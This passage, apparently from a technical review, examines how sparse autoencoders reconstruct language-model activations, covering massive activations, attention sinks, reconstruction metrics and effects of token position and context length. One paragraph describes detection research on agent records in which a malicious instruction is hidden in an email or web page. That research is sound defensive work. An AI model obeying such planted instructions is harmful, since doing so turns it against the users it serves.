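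The value route has less protection. At the first token, an error of length 150 on a vector of norm 3,000 is a relative error of 5%. At an ordinary token, an error of length 80 on a vector of norm 100 is a relative error of 80%. Normalization rescales each error along with its vector, so their lengths shrink to about 3.2 and 51. The head then multiplies them by 0.80 and 0.002, giving 2.6 and 0.1. If the head's value map treats both errors alike, the error at the first token still changes the head's output about 25 times as much as the error at one ordinary token. The errors at 99 such ordinary tokens, in random directions, would together come to about 1.0.

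The absolute error may matter again near the end of the network. Suppose an SAE rebuilds the massive part as 2,850. Normalization removes the difference from the inputs to the layers in between, so the late blocks should still subtract about 3,000. That leaves −150, which is larger in magnitude than the content's length of 100. By then few layers remain to carry the error to later tokens, so it would mainly harm the first token's own prediction.

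### Whether massive activations cause the sinks

This explanation assumes that heads attend to the sink token because of its massive activations. Attention sinks and massive activations usually occur at the same tokens, but researchers disagree about whether one causes the other.

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues tested whether massive activations cause attention sinks by removing the first feed-forward network's output at BOS in LLaMA3 8B. The norm of BOS, normally about 100 times that of other tokens, then stayed within twice theirs. The share of heads that gave BOS an average of at least 30% of their attention fell from between 0.85 and 1.0 to zero. The order in which massive activations and sinks appear is also consistent with this. *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning* (2026) reports that massive activations appear two layers before the sink in GPT-2,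 one layer before it in Pythia and at the same layer in Llama. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) likewise finds that massive activations arise in one layer and constrain attention in the layers after it.

Opposing evidence comes from Sun, Canziani and colleagues, who trained 7-billion-parameter models that differed in one design choice. In the standard model, the largest activation was 3,818 and the sink ratio, a measure of how common sinks are, was 46%.

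| Change | Largest activation | Sink ratio | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3,818 | 46.0% | 10.1 |
| Extra normalization after each block | 520 | 44.7% | 9.8 |
| The same, with input normalization only for queries and keys | 92 | 42.0% | 10.0 |
| An element-wise squashing function in place of normalization | 153 | 61.0% | 10.0 |
| Loss counted only from position 1,024 onward | 38,470 | 13.0% | 10.1 |

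The three models with altered normalization have sinks but much smaller massive activations, while the last model has enormous massive activations but few sinks. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) cites another case, a training change called V-scale that suppresses massive activations while sinks persist.

These results are compatible. A standard model learns to identify the sink by its massive activations, so removing them after training destroys the sink, while a model trained without them learns another way to single out the first token. The experiments on finished models are more relevant here because researchers splice SAEs into finished models. However, the retraining experiments suggest that in a model that has sinks without massive activations, a bad reconstruction of the first token could still disrupt attention, and an evaluator would not be able to spot the risk by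 looking for an unusual norm.

### Why reconstruction scores miss the error

The FVU contains no term for how many later positions read from a token. Take a sequence with the first token from above (norm about 3,000, error 150) and 99 ordinary tokens (norm 100, error 80), and ignore the mean activation for simplicity:

$$\mathrm{FVU} \approx \frac{150^2 + 99 \times 80^2}{3{,}000^2 + 99 \times 100^2} = \frac{656{,}100}{9{,}990{,}000} \approx 6.6\%$$

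The FVU of 6.6% looks good, although the SAE leaves 64% of the squared length unexplained at 99 of the 100 tokens. Removing the first token's error completely would lower the FVU only to 6.3%, even though that error would affect later positions more than any other.

The same large vector also determines PC1. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues prove this for activations without the mean subtracted. The leading direction is the one along which the squared projections of all the activations have the largest sum. Let $M$ be the first token's squared norm and $R$ the sum of the other tokens' squared norms. The squared projections onto the first token's direction sum to at least $M$, so the leading direction accounts for at least $M/(M+R)$ of the total squared norm, which is 90% in the example. Subtracting the mean first, as PC1 requires, makes little difference here.

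The split of the FVU into a PC1 part and a content part, which the previous section used, follows from Pythagoras's theorem. Let $E_1$ be the total squared error along PC1 and $E_\perp$ the total squared error in all other directions. If $V$ is the total variance and $w_1$ is PC1's share of it, then

$$\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{total}} = \frac{E_1 + E_\perp}{V} = w_1\,\frac{E_1}{w_1 V} + (1-w_1)\,\frac{E_\perp}{(1-w_1)V}$$

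The two fractions on the right are the FVU along PC1 and the content FVU, which is the FVU computed after removing PC1. If the SAE reconstructs PC1 almost perfectly, $E_1$ is close to zero and

$$\frac{\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{content}}}{\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{total}}} \approx \frac{1}{1-w_1}$$

In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, from November 2026, error along PC1 makes up less than 0.3% of the total, and the approximation holds to within 0.2% in nine models. Five of them show how much the ratio varies:

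| Model | PC1's share of variance | Total FVU | Content FVU | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.89% | 0.04% | 33.0% | 892 |
| GPT-2 | 96.9% | 0.44% | 14.1% | 32 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7% | 0.83% | 25.5% | 31 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 96.2% | 0.86% | 22.7% | 26 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69.3% | 6.7% | 21.7% | 3.3 |

By total FVU, the Qwen SAEs are the best of the five. By content FVU they are the worst.

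Part of the Qwen error falls on the massive tokens themselves. At the 1.9% of tokens with norms above about 2,850, the error outside PC1 has a root-mean-square length of 145, compared with 34 at other tokens. The relative error there is roughly 5% or less, but these tokens account for about a quarter of all squared error outside PC1. One likely reason is that about 63 of the 64 directions active at such a token are partly aligned with PC1, which leaves little capacity for anything else. GPT-2 and Pythia-1.4B SAEs use their active directions in the same way at large-norm tokens, but their absolute error outside PC1 is smaller at those tokens than at ordinary ones, so a large norm does not guarantee a large absolute error.

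PC1 matters to the model's predictions as well as to the score. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* tests this without an SAE by replacing every token's PC1 coordinate with the overall mean. This raises the loss by 0.8 nats in GPT-2, 2.0 in Llama-3.1-8B and 5.9 in Qwen-2.5-7B, while the same edit to a random direction changes it by about 0.01 or less. Using the mean for each token position instead almost eliminates the increase in GPT-2 and Llama, but still raises the loss by 1.9 nats in Qwen.

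The difference probably comes from where the massive activations are. When the first position is excluded, PC1's share of the variance falls from about 97% to 4% in GPT-2 and 3% in Llama-3.1-8B, but only from 99.9% to 99.7% in Qwen-2.5-7B. Qwen must therefore also have massive activations at later tokens, in positions that vary from text to text. Llama's result depends on the BOS token, because without it PC1 still accounts for 91% of the variance after the first position is excluded. An evaluator who leaves out the first token therefore cannot assume that the remaining tokens have no massive activations.

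## Measurements by position within the usual context length

In 2024, researchers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind separately measured how well SAEs reconstruct activations at each position of a text. Both groups found later positions harder to reconstruct than early ones. OpenAI's researchers found that the loss rose most at the first position, while Google DeepMind's saw signs that it rose slightly less over the first few tokens than later. Most of this apparent conflict comes from differences in which token each group treated as the first and how it scaled the error.

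### The first position in GPT-2 small

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI used contexts of 64 tokens. They centred each activation and scaled it to length 1 before passing it to the SAE, and they defined normalized error as the FVU of the scaled vectors. By this measure, the first position was by far the easiest to reconstruct, and reconstruction became gradually harder at later positions.

At most layers of GPT-2 small, activations at the first position have more than ten times the norm of those elsewhere. At these layers, Gao and colleagues found significantly worse loss and KL divergence for the first position after splicing in the reconstructions, despite its lower normalized error. At the earliest layers and the final layer, where the first activation has a more ordinary norm, its error and loss increase also looked more typical. The anomaly therefore coincides with the large norm, although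 the earliest and final layers differ from the rest in other ways too.

They do not make clear whether they scored this loss at the first position or at later positions that the first one affects. A figure caption refers to "first position token loss", which suggests that they replaced every activation and scored the first position's own prediction. The extra loss would then come entirely from the first token's reconstruction, because that token can attend only to itself. But they interpret the result to mean that the large-norm directions matter for the loss on other tokens and not on the current one. That interpretation would also fit an experiment that replaced only the first activation and scored the rest of the text.

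The interpretation fits both readings. If the loss is for the first position's prediction of the second token, the SAE may reconstruct the large part of the activation well, giving a low normalized error, but lose the small part that helps predict that token.

A low normalized error can hide a large error in the original units. If the first activation is $R$ times as long as an ordinary one, and its normalized squared error is $f$ times as large, then its squared error in the original units is larger by a factor of

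$$R^2 f$$

In the previous section's invented example, the first token has norm 3,000 and error 150, while ordinary tokens have norm 100 and error 80. This gives $R = 30$ and $f = 0.0025/0.64 = 1/256$, so $R^2 f \approx 3.5$. The SAE's normalized squared error is therefore 256 times smaller at the first token than at ordinary tokens, but its squared error in the original units is about 3.5 times larger.

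Scaling also changes what the SAE learns. When a token has ten times the usual norm, an error of a given length adds only a hundredth as much to the training loss as it would at an ordinary token, so training does little to reduce it. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* tested OpenAI's GPT-2 SAEs, and its results suggest that this happens. For one of these SAEs, the content FVU is 1.03 times the total FVU on scaled activations and 10.9 times on the original ones. If PC1 has about 96.9% of the original variance at that layer, as it does in the middle of GPT-2, the error outside PC1 makes up $0.031 \times 10.9 \approx 34\%$ of the total squared error, and the error along PC1 makes up about 66%. In SAEs trained on unscaled activations, PC1's share of the error is below 0.3%.

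PC1 in GPT-2 mostly reflects the first token's massive activations, and for the reasons given in the previous section, an error in their size should mainly harm the prediction made at that token. This makes it more plausible, but not certain, that Gao and colleagues included the first position when they measured the loss.

### Reconstruction error in Gemma 2

Lieberum and colleagues at Google DeepMind plotted results by position for Gemma 2 9B. They used 2,048 sequences of 1,024 tokens and masked special tokens, so their curves start at the first text token after BOS. The SAEs had 131,000 directions and came from the middle of the network.

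Reconstruction error started close to zero and rose quickly over the first few tokens. After that, the curve depended on which activations the SAE reconstructs:

| Activations | Reconstruction error by position |
|---|---|
| Attention outputs | Rises throughout, but is essentially flat after about 100 tokens |
| Feed-forward outputs | Peaks at around the tenth token, then declines slightly |
| Residual stream | Rises throughout and levels off more gradually |

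Other models, layers, dictionary sizes and sparsity settings gave qualitatively similar curves. Lieberum and colleagues speculate that attention is most useful for tracking long-range dependencies, which requires a lot of earlier text. Feed-forward networks do much local processing, such as recognising short word sequences, which requires little context.

This explanation fits the shapes of the curves, but changes in the activations' norm could also produce them. Lieberum and colleagues divide all activations at a layer by the same number, so activations with larger norms still have larger norms after scaling and tend to have larger errors. If the variance of the activations doubled between positions 5 and 500, the error would double even if the SAE left the same fraction unexplained at both. Computing FVU at each position with that position's own variance would separate the two effects.

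Vector length is less likely to explain the feed-forward curve. Gemma 2 normalizes the output of each feed-forward network, and Lieberum and colleagues train on the normalized vectors, whose lengths differ only because of a learned scale for each dimension. They take attention outputs before the corresponding normalization, and residual stream vectors have no fixed length.

The very low error at the start may have a simpler cause, the small number of possible activations. The activation at the first text token depends only on BOS and that token, so it can take at most about 256,000 values in Gemma 2, one for each vocabulary entry. An SAE with 131,000 directions could learn the common values almost individually. One position later there are about 65 billion possible pairs of tokens, so the SAE has to build most activations from parts it learned from other combinations.

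### Why later activations may be harder

Gao and colleagues suggest that the residual stream contains more features at later positions. In *Priors in Time*, Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025) found some support for this in the activations themselves. They estimated the intrinsic dimension of the activations at each position, which is roughly the number of independent coordinates needed to describe how activations vary from text to text. It rose steadily with position in two language models but stayed nearly constant in artificial data whose statistics they had made independent of position.

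A simple model shows why this would increase a TopK SAE's reconstruction error. Suppose an activation is the sum of $m$ equally strong features at right angles to each other, and the SAE can represent only $k$ of them. It then leaves a fraction $1 - k/m$ of the activation's squared length unexplained. With $k = 32$, that fraction is zero for an activation with 32 features, 20% for one with 40 and 50% for one with 64.

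A JumpReLU SAE can activate more directions at later tokens, but each one adds a penalty to its training loss. For the SAEs in Lieberum and colleagues' position curves, the penalty is 0.001 per direction, on a scale where the average squared length of an activation is 1. An extra direction therefore lowers the loss only if it reduces the squared error by more than 0.001. If later activations contain more features but have a similar total length, more of these features will be too weak to reduce the error by that much.

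Lubana and colleagues show that standard SAE objectives amount to assuming that the number of active directions follows the same distribution at every position. They also prove that an SAE with too few active directions must switch between sets of directions for nearby activations, even when its error is low. The theorem therefore predicts unstable explanations, but it doesn't imply that reconstruction error rises with position.

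In the two models, projecting an activation onto those at 500 earlier positions explained up to 80% of its variance. Their remedy, Temporal Feature Analysis, therefore uses attention to predict part of each activation from earlier activations and applies a sparse code only to the rest. On Gemma-2-2B, its normalized error was 0.139 on simple stories, compared with 0.152 for the best standard SAE. The two tied at 0.139 on web text, and the standard SAE was slightly better on code, at 0.149 compared with 0.152. If the build-up of context were the main obstacle to reconstruction, one might expect a larger gain. However, these errors are averages over whole texts, so a loss at early positions could cancel out a gain at late ones.

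### Loss and KL divergence by position

Reconstruction error can rise without a matching rise in loss. Lieberum and colleagues also plotted the loss increase by position, but the results were too noisy for a firm conclusion. They saw only signs that the increase was slightly smaller for the first few tokens, particularly with residual-stream SAEs.

Even a firm result of this kind would have several possible explanations. The SAE reconstructs early tokens better, and errors can reach their predictions from only a few earlier positions. A badly reconstructed BOS token may also disturb attention less at the start of a text, because there are few other tokens to attend to. In the earlier example of a head whose score for the sink falls from 6 to 4, the combined weight on 99 other tokens rose from 20% to 64%. If there were only one other token, its weight would rise from 0.2% to 1.8%.

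A lower loss increase at the start would hardly affect the average at these sequence lengths. If splicing didn't raise the loss at the first ten of 1,024 positions and raised it equally at the rest, the average increase would be 1% lower than the increase at the later positions. On contexts of 64 tokens, it would be 16% lower. The early part of the curve matters most to researchers who use SAEs on short prompts, since all of their tokens may fall in the range where the error is still rising.

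In 2024, a researcher compared SAE reconstructions in GPT-2 small with random vectors equally distant from the original activations, and broke down the results by position. The experiment used 128-token sequences and replaced the activations at every position. The researcher plotted the KL divergence caused by the SAE reconstructions minus that caused by the random vectors, and reported only "some relationship" between this gap and absolute position.

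This gap measures something different from the loss increase in Gemma 2. If the model is unusually sensitive to any error at some position, both KL divergences rise there, and subtracting one from the other removes at least part of the effect. The remaining gap shows where SAE errors are worse than random errors of the same size. A position where splicing does a lot of damage can therefore have a small gap.

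GPT-2 may also have its own position effects, because it adds a learned vector for each position to the residual stream. These vectors span about 20 dimensions, so an SAE might need about 20 active directions just to represent a token's position. Gemma 2 encodes position inside the attention computation instead, so its SAEs don't need these extra directions.

In a chat, position also determines who wrote the text. Lieberum and colleagues spliced SAEs trained on the base version of Gemma 2 9B into the chat version and measured the loss separately on users' prompts and on the model's responses. On responses, the loss rose almost as little as with SAEs trained on the chat version. On prompts, splicing sometimes lowered the loss. They attribute this to chat training, which rewards good responses but not accurate prediction of what users write, so a change to the activations can improve those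 predictions by chance. A plot of the loss increase by position in chats would thus be lower near the start, where the user's prompt is, for reasons unrelated to reconstruction quality.

### Why the results for early tokens seem to conflict

The two groups did not measure the same thing at the start of a text:

| | Gao and colleagues | Lieberum and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-2 small | Gemma 2 9B |
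| Context length | 64 tokens | 1,024 tokens |
| First position in the results | The attention sink | The first text token after BOS |
| Scaling of activations | Each to length 1 | All by the same factor |
| Reconstruction error there | Very low | Close to zero |
| Effect on predictions | Significantly worse at the first position | Possibly slightly less damage over the first few tokens |

Lieberum and colleagues left the BOS token out of their curves, which explains most of their disagreement with Gao and colleagues. In GPT-2 small, massive activations occur only at the first position, where Gao and colleagues found the unusual loss. BOS is the corresponding token in Gemma 2, so the first few tokens in Lieberum and colleagues' curves are better compared with positions 2, 3 and 4 in GPT-2. Gao and colleagues describe no unusual damage at those positions, and both groups found that reconstruction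 gets harder from there on.

Both groups report a low error at the start, despite the very different tokens, because they measure error in different units. In GPT-2 the first activation is huge and nearly the same in every text, so even a substantial error is small relative to the activation's length. In Gemma 2 the first text token has a low error on a scale that all positions share, so a low error is more informative for that token than for GPT-2's first position. If Lieberum and colleagues had included BOS without changing their units, its error could have been far larger than at any other position, particularly since they trained their SAEs without it.

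A reconstruction error at one position can raise the loss at later positions, which limits what either result shows about later tokens. Masking BOS removes its prediction from the curve, but an error in its reconstruction could still raise the loss at every later position, perhaps by a similar amount across most of the curve. The curve alone would not identify BOS as the source. Gao and colleagues' result would be evidence of this effect only if they scored later tokens. If they scored the first position, the result shows how badly the SAE harms one prediction per text, and finding the effect on later predictions would still require replacing the first activation alone.

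The two sets of results are therefore compatible. An SAE could do the most damage at the attention sink, the least at the next few tokens, and then slightly more as the context grows. These two studies can't confirm that pattern, because they used different models and SAEs, and neither gives a clear curve of the loss increase over ordinary positions.

### SAE suites from 2025 and 2026

Newer and larger SAE suites have added little to these curves. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) released SAEs for five Gemma 3 models, along with transcoders, which predict a feed-forward network's output from its input, and crosscoders, which reconstruct activations at several layers with one shared set of directions. They again evaluated on 2,048 sequences of 1,024 tokens and masked special tokens, but reported only averages over positions. As in the first release, splicing raised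 the loss more for residual-stream SAEs than for the other SAEs.

Transcoders and crosscoders need separate position curves because they replace different activations. A transcoder replaces only what one feed-forward network adds to the residual stream, so an error at the first token should raise the loss less than in a residual-stream splice, unless that network writes the massive activations. A crosscoder replaces activations at several layers, so an error at the first token can reach later tokens from each of those layers.

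*Qwen-Scope* (2026) introduces SAEs for seven Qwen models and goes straight from training to applications such as steering and data classification. The Qwen team removed activations with extremely large norms from the training data, and in Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B these came most often from the first token. An SAE trained on few or no such activations may reconstruct them badly even by normalized error, which would be the opposite of OpenAI's finding that the first position is the easiest to reconstruct. An evaluator would have to plot the first token separately to find out.

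Running more sequences would reduce the noise that obscured the Gemma 2 loss curve. By the earlier estimate, about 19,000 sequences would give the difference between two positions to within 0.01 nats. Lieberum and colleagues already ran 20,000 sequences of 1,024 tokens to count how often each SAE direction was active, and McDougall and colleagues ran 50,000 for the same purpose, which would narrow the margin to about 0.006 nats. Measuring the loss takes more compute per sequence because the model must run in full both with and without the splice, but the sequences are short and the curve needs only one layer.

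## What happens in contexts longer than the autoencoder was trained on

The position curves in the previous section stop at 1,024 tokens, but people run language models on whole books and codebases. Researchers usually train SAEs on much shorter texts. Gao and colleagues used contexts of 64 tokens, an early set of SAEs for Pythia-70M used the first 128 tokens of random documents, and *Llama Scope* used the first 1,024 tokens of each document. Activations from the same document are highly correlated, so short contexts from many documents provide more variety for the same number of training tokens. But an activation at token 5,000 may be unlike anything in the training data.

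### What changes deeper in a text

Later activations may simply contain more information, as the steady rise in intrinsic dimension with position suggests. To estimate that dimension at position $t$, Lubana and colleagues scale each activation to length 1 and average the squared cosine similarity over pairs of texts. The estimate is the reciprocal:

$$d_t = \frac{1}{\operatorname{mean}_{i \neq j}\,(x_{t,i}^\top x_{t,j})^2}$$

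If the activations spread evenly over $k$ perpendicular directions, $d_t$ equals $k$. If $d_t$ keeps rising past the training length, an SAE with a fixed number of active directions will leave more and more of the activations unexplained. But the formula doesn't subtract the mean activation, so a component that all texts share lowers $d_t$. If such a component made up half of every activation's squared length, $d_t$ could not exceed 4, however varied the other half was. Some of the rise in $d_t$ could come from this shared component shrinking.

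The directions may also depend on position. An SAE trained on 64-token contexts from GPT-2 was not trained on the learned position vectors that the model adds after token 64. Llama and Gemma models add no such vectors, but their activations still change over a text. Lubana and colleagues compared each activation with those 5 to 20 tokens earlier and found that the typical similarity depended on the pair's position in the text. This shows that nearby activations relate to each other differently at later positions, but not that new directions appear there.

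Finally, some kinds of text rarely occur near the start of a document. The training text for *Llama Scope* includes books and scientific papers, but after the cut at 1,024 tokens it probably contains many abstracts and very few bibliographies. Training on short excerpts from the middle and end of documents would fix this without requiring long contexts, but it wouldn't help with the other two problems.

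An evaluator could separate these effects by running the same passage alone, after the 7,000 tokens that precede it in the document, and after 7,000 tokens of unrelated text. The passage is the same in all three runs, so differences in its reconstruction error can't come from the kind of text it contains. If the error rises equally after related and unrelated text, the cause is probably position or length rather than accumulated information about the document.

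### The Llama SAEs at 8,192 tokens

In 2024, *Llama Scope* tested SAEs on contexts eight times as long as those they were trained on. It took the 166 documents with more than 8,192 tokens in L-Eval, a benchmark for long-context language models, and cut each to 8,192, for 1.3 million tokens in total. In the last 1,024 tokens, the average reconstruction error was 0.0086, 12% above the level on the training data. L0 rose from 50 to 55. The paper describes the decline in performance as slight and as levelling off at around 8,192 tokens.

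L0, the number of active directions, could rise because the team converts its TopK SAEs to JumpReLU after training. They choose a threshold that gives an average of 50 active directions on the training text, but other text can activate more. At the end of these documents, the SAEs used 10% more directions and still had 12% more error. A strict TopK SAE would have kept using 50 directions, and its error would probably have risen further.

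The levelling off is less certain than the rise, because 8,192 is also the last position tested. The error could stay flat beyond it or keep rising slowly. The 12% also comes from comparing the ends of L-Eval documents with a different collection of text, so it includes any difference in difficulty between the two. Comparing the first and last 1,024 tokens of the same documents would remove most of that difference, though not the effect of passages that occur only near the end.

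The test's main limitation is that it measured reconstruction error and L0, not loss. One of the team's middle-layer SAEs raises the loss by 0.162 nats on ordinary text. If the loss increase were proportional to the squared error, 12% more error would raise that to 0.181 nats. But the team's own results give little reason to trust this assumption. With the same L0, the same SAE raises the loss by only 0.090 nats in the chat version of the model on chat data. The team attributes the smaller increase to chat tasks being more robust to the SAE's errors. Since changing the model and text can nearly halve the loss increase, a 12% change in reconstruction error is a poor guide to the loss at token 8,000.

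### How context length changes the mixture of tokens

Even the reconstruction score can change with context length for reasons unrelated to how well an SAE handles late positions. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, from November 2026, includes a test of a published SAE for Pythia-160M at three context lengths, with about 100,000 tokens for each:

| Context length | Tokens included | PC1's share of variance | Total FVU | Content FVU |
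|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | All | 87.6% | 0.024 | 0.194 |
| 128 | All but the first position | 80.0% | 0.040 | 0.203 |
| 512 | All | 66.6% | 0.063 | 0.189 |
| 512 | All but the first position | 55.0% | 0.086 | 0.191 |
| 2,049 | All | 33.0% | 0.119 | 0.178 |
| 2,049 | All but end-of-sequence markers | 31.6% | 0.122 | 0.178 |

The SAE's total FVU gets five times worse between 128 and 2,049 tokens, while its content FVU, which leaves out PC1, improves slightly.

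The two scores diverge because first tokens, with their massive activations, become rarer, going from one token in 128 in the shortest contexts to one in 2,049 in the longest. Because the SAE reconstructs PC1 almost perfectly, the total variance falls much more than the total error, and the ratio of error to variance rises. The share of variance outside PC1 grows from 12.4% to 67.0%, a factor of 5.4, while content FVU falls to 0.92 times its earlier value. The product of these two factors is 5.0, which accounts for the whole increase in total FVU.

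The figures in the table support this explanation. If each context contains a fixed number of tokens with massive activations, making contexts four times longer should divide the ratio of PC1 variance to all other variance by about four. The figures give a ratio of 7.1 at 128 tokens, 2.0 at 512 and 0.49 at 2,049, so it falls by factors of 3.5 and 4.1.

An evaluator who excludes only the first token will still see an apparent decline with length. Without that token, total FVU still doubles between 128 and 512 tokens, and PC1 still has 80% of the variance at 128. Some later tokens in each context must therefore have massive activations too, like the first full stop or line break in LLaMA2-7B, and they also make up a smaller share of longer contexts.

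The small improvement in content FVU is harder to interpret. It doesn't necessarily contradict the GPT-2 and Gemma 2 results, in which reconstruction got harder at later positions, because those results are curves over positions, while each row of the table averages over a whole context. Content FVU is also relative to the variance outside PC1, so it can fall while the error rises. And the table doesn't list the length of this SAE's training sequences, which may be 2,049 tokens or more.

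### Packed documents

The 2,049-token contexts in this test are packed, meaning they come from texts joined end to end with end-of-sequence markers between them. A context can begin partway through a text, and a new text can begin partway through a context. The new text's tokens can attend to the unrelated text before them unless the evaluator blocks it. The token at position 1,500 might be the fifth word of an article, so packed contexts test late positions but not necessarily long documents.

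Without packing, contexts may be much shorter than the stated length. In another measurement on Pythia-160M, *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* uses separate Wikipedia passages and raises the maximum length from 128 to 512 tokens. PC1's share of the variance falls only from 92.4% to 91.1%, because most passages are short, so the higher limit adds only a third more tokens. In the table above, where nearly every context is full, the same change in length lowers PC1's share from 87.6% to 66.6%.

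The packed test contains only 22 end-of-sequence markers among 100,000 tokens, fewer than one for every two contexts, but leaving them out raises total FVU by 2%. A plot of loss against context position in packed text mixes tokens that follow thousands of words of relevant text with tokens that follow almost none. Recording each token's position in its document as well would make it possible to separate them.

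### SAEs that carry information between tokens

A standard SAE reconstructs each activation separately, although much of what an activation contains comes from earlier text. In *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026) tested whether this makes the reconstructions less accurate. To each reconstruction from standard SAEs for Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B, they added a weighted copy of the directions that had been active some tokens earlier. This reduced the error on natural documents, but by less as the distance between the tokens grew. It didn't reduce the error when the earlier activations came from text made of unrelated sentences. Some of what a standard SAE misses is therefore information that persists through a document, which fits the idea that accumulated context makes later tokens harder to reconstruct.

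In their own design, the Persistent SAE, Luo and colleagues give each direction $j$ a memory, $m_{j,t}$. At every token, the memory moves part of the way towards the direction's current sparse weight, $z_{j,t}$, and the decoder receives the memory instead of the weight:

$$m_{j,t} = m_{j,t-1} + (1-\lambda_j)\,(z_{j,t} - m_{j,t-1})$$

where $\lambda_j$ is a number between 0 and 0.999 that training sets separately for each direction. With $\lambda_j = 0.9$, the contribution of a token halves every 7 tokens, and with 0.999 it halves about every 693. Most directions end up with short memories.

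On average, the memory doesn't improve reconstruction. Persistent SAEs explain 93% of the variance in Pythia-160M and 73% in Gemma-2-2B, compared with 94% and 73% for the best standard SAEs, and they use about three more active directions per token. These averages cover whole sequences, so the memory could still help at late positions.

The memory also adds a new possible source of error in long contexts. Luo and colleagues train on sequences of 256 tokens and reset every memory to zero at the start of each. If a direction is active at a constant level, its memory reaches a fraction $1-\lambda_j^n$ of that level after $n$ tokens. For $\lambda_j = 0.999$, the fraction is 23% after 256 tokens and 87% after 2,048. At 2,048 tokens, the decoder would receive a value nearly four times as large as at the end of a training sequence, and its reconstruction could overshoot.

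Two experiments suggest that standard SAEs have trouble with information from earlier text. Luo and colleagues ran Gemma-2-2B on records of AI agents, some of which contained a malicious instruction hidden in an email or web page. They trained a simple classifier to detect the instruction at the end of the untrusted text, then tested it at positions up to 350 tokens later. Its accuracy fell towards chance with standard SAEs, while the slowest 1% of Persistent SAE directions retained a clearer signal. They did not retrain the classifier for the later positions, so part of the drop could be because standard SAEs represent the same information differently there.

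In the other experiment, Lubana and colleagues placed nine words on a three-by-three grid and gave the model a 500-token random walk between neighbouring words. The model can infer the grid only from the walk. The grid was visible in the model's activations and in the part of their Temporal Feature Analysis that predicts each activation from earlier ones, but only partly in the codes of standard SAEs. They then swapped the representation at the last token for that of another word. The model's next-word predictions changed as the grid implied for four of the nine words when they swapped the predicted part, but never when they swapped standard SAE codes. This tests predictions more directly than reconstruction error does, but the swap used a low-dimensional summary of the codes, and a full SAE reconstruction might preserve more of the grid.

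### Loss beyond the training length

Published measurements of how much splicing raises the loss beyond an SAE's training context length are hard to find. *Llama Scope* measures the loss on text like the training data and in chats, but not in its long-context test. The Pythia-160M test covers only reconstruction, and the work on SAEs with memory relies mainly on reconstruction scores and classifiers. Measurements also seem to be missing for long reasoning traces and for questions whose answers depend on distant text.

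Reconstruction error can't replace measurements of the loss in long contexts, because the prediction at token 8,000 can depend on 8,000 imperfectly reconstructed positions. If a head attends evenly to all of them and their errors are independent, averaging shrinks the error to about 1/89 of its size at a single token. An error that is the same at every token doesn't shrink. A head that retrieves one distant fact attends mostly to one token, so it receives nearly all of that token's error. The same reconstruction error may therefore raise the loss much more for some predictions than for others.

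Averaging the loss over the whole text would also hide failures of retrieval. Suppose a text gives a person's name at token 200 and the model needs it at token 7,000. If splicing raises the loss on the name by 5 nats and leaves all other predictions unchanged, the average over 8,192 predictions rises by only 0.0006 nats. An evaluator would have to score the name separately. Moving the sentence that introduces the name, while keeping the text the same length, would show whether the loss rises more when the name was given further back.

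## How unevenly the damage is spread over tokens, and whether rare tokens suffer most

In March 2024, wesg published histograms of the damage at individual tokens when SAE reconstructions replace GPT-2 small's activations, one layer at a time. The histograms cover 2 million tokens, in sequences of 128, and measure the damage as both KL divergence and loss increase.

The KL histograms have long tails, so wesg cut the axis off at 1 nat to keep them legible and gave each layer's 99.9th percentile separately. On average, the SAE reconstructions do more damage than random errors of the same size, and wesg attributes this excess to a shift of the whole distribution rather than to a few outliers.

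### A long tail and a shifted distribution

A distribution can have a long tail and also be shifted as a whole. Suppose random errors cause a KL divergence of 0.01 nats at 90% of tokens, 0.1 at 9% and 1 at the remaining 1%. The table compares these errors with those of two hypothetical SAEs that each cause three times as much KL divergence on average.

| | Random errors | SAE with triple damage everywhere | SAE with extra damage at 1% of tokens |
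|---|---|---|---|
| KL at 90% of tokens | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| KL at 9% of tokens | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| KL at 1% of tokens | 1 | 3 | 6.6 |
| Mean | 0.028 | 0.084 | 0.084 |
| Share from the worst 1% | 36% | 36% | 79% |

If SAE errors do three times as much damage as random noise at every token, outliers don't explain the difference. Without the worst 1% of tokens, the SAE's average damage would still be three times that of the random errors, even though those tokens account for 36% of its total damage. The histograms resemble this case, so they are evidence against the idea that SAE errors are worse than noise because of a few badly damaged tokens. They don't show how concentrated the damage itself is, because the post doesn't report the share that comes from the worst tokens.

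The whole histogram can shift even if the SAE does worse than noise at only some tokens. In a test that replaced the activation at a single position, wesg compared each SAE reconstruction with 500 random vectors. Many reconstructions did about as much damage as a typical random vector, and many did far more. In an ordinary splice, errors at badly reconstructed tokens also affect later predictions, which may be part of why the whole histogram shifts.

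The shift also depends on which random errors are used. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) cites two follow-up experiments in GPT-2 in which the excess disappeared when the random error pointed along the difference between two real activations. This fits the earlier caveat that random errors may be too mild a baseline, which alone would shift the whole distribution. The long tail is the more secure finding, because the SAE's own KL divergence doesn't depend on any baseline.

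### Tokens that are hard at every layer

A token's excess KL divergence was larger where the reconstruction pointed further away from the original activation, and it had a small correlation with the number of active directions. The strongest correlation wesg found was with the same token's excess when a different SAE replaced another layer, which suggests that some tokens are consistently hard for SAEs to represent.

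Fragile predictions could produce the same correlation. In the invented example, the SAE does three times as much damage as random errors at every token, yet its excess is 0.02 nats at most tokens and 2 nats at the worst 1%. If the same predictions are fragile no matter which layer an experimenter disturbs, their excess will be large at every layer. Dividing the SAE's KL divergence by that of the random errors, instead of subtracting, would distinguish fragile predictions from bad reconstructions. The correlation could also arise because the residual stream carries most of its content from one layer to the next, so whatever the SAE misses at layer 6 is probably still there for another SAE to miss at layer 7.

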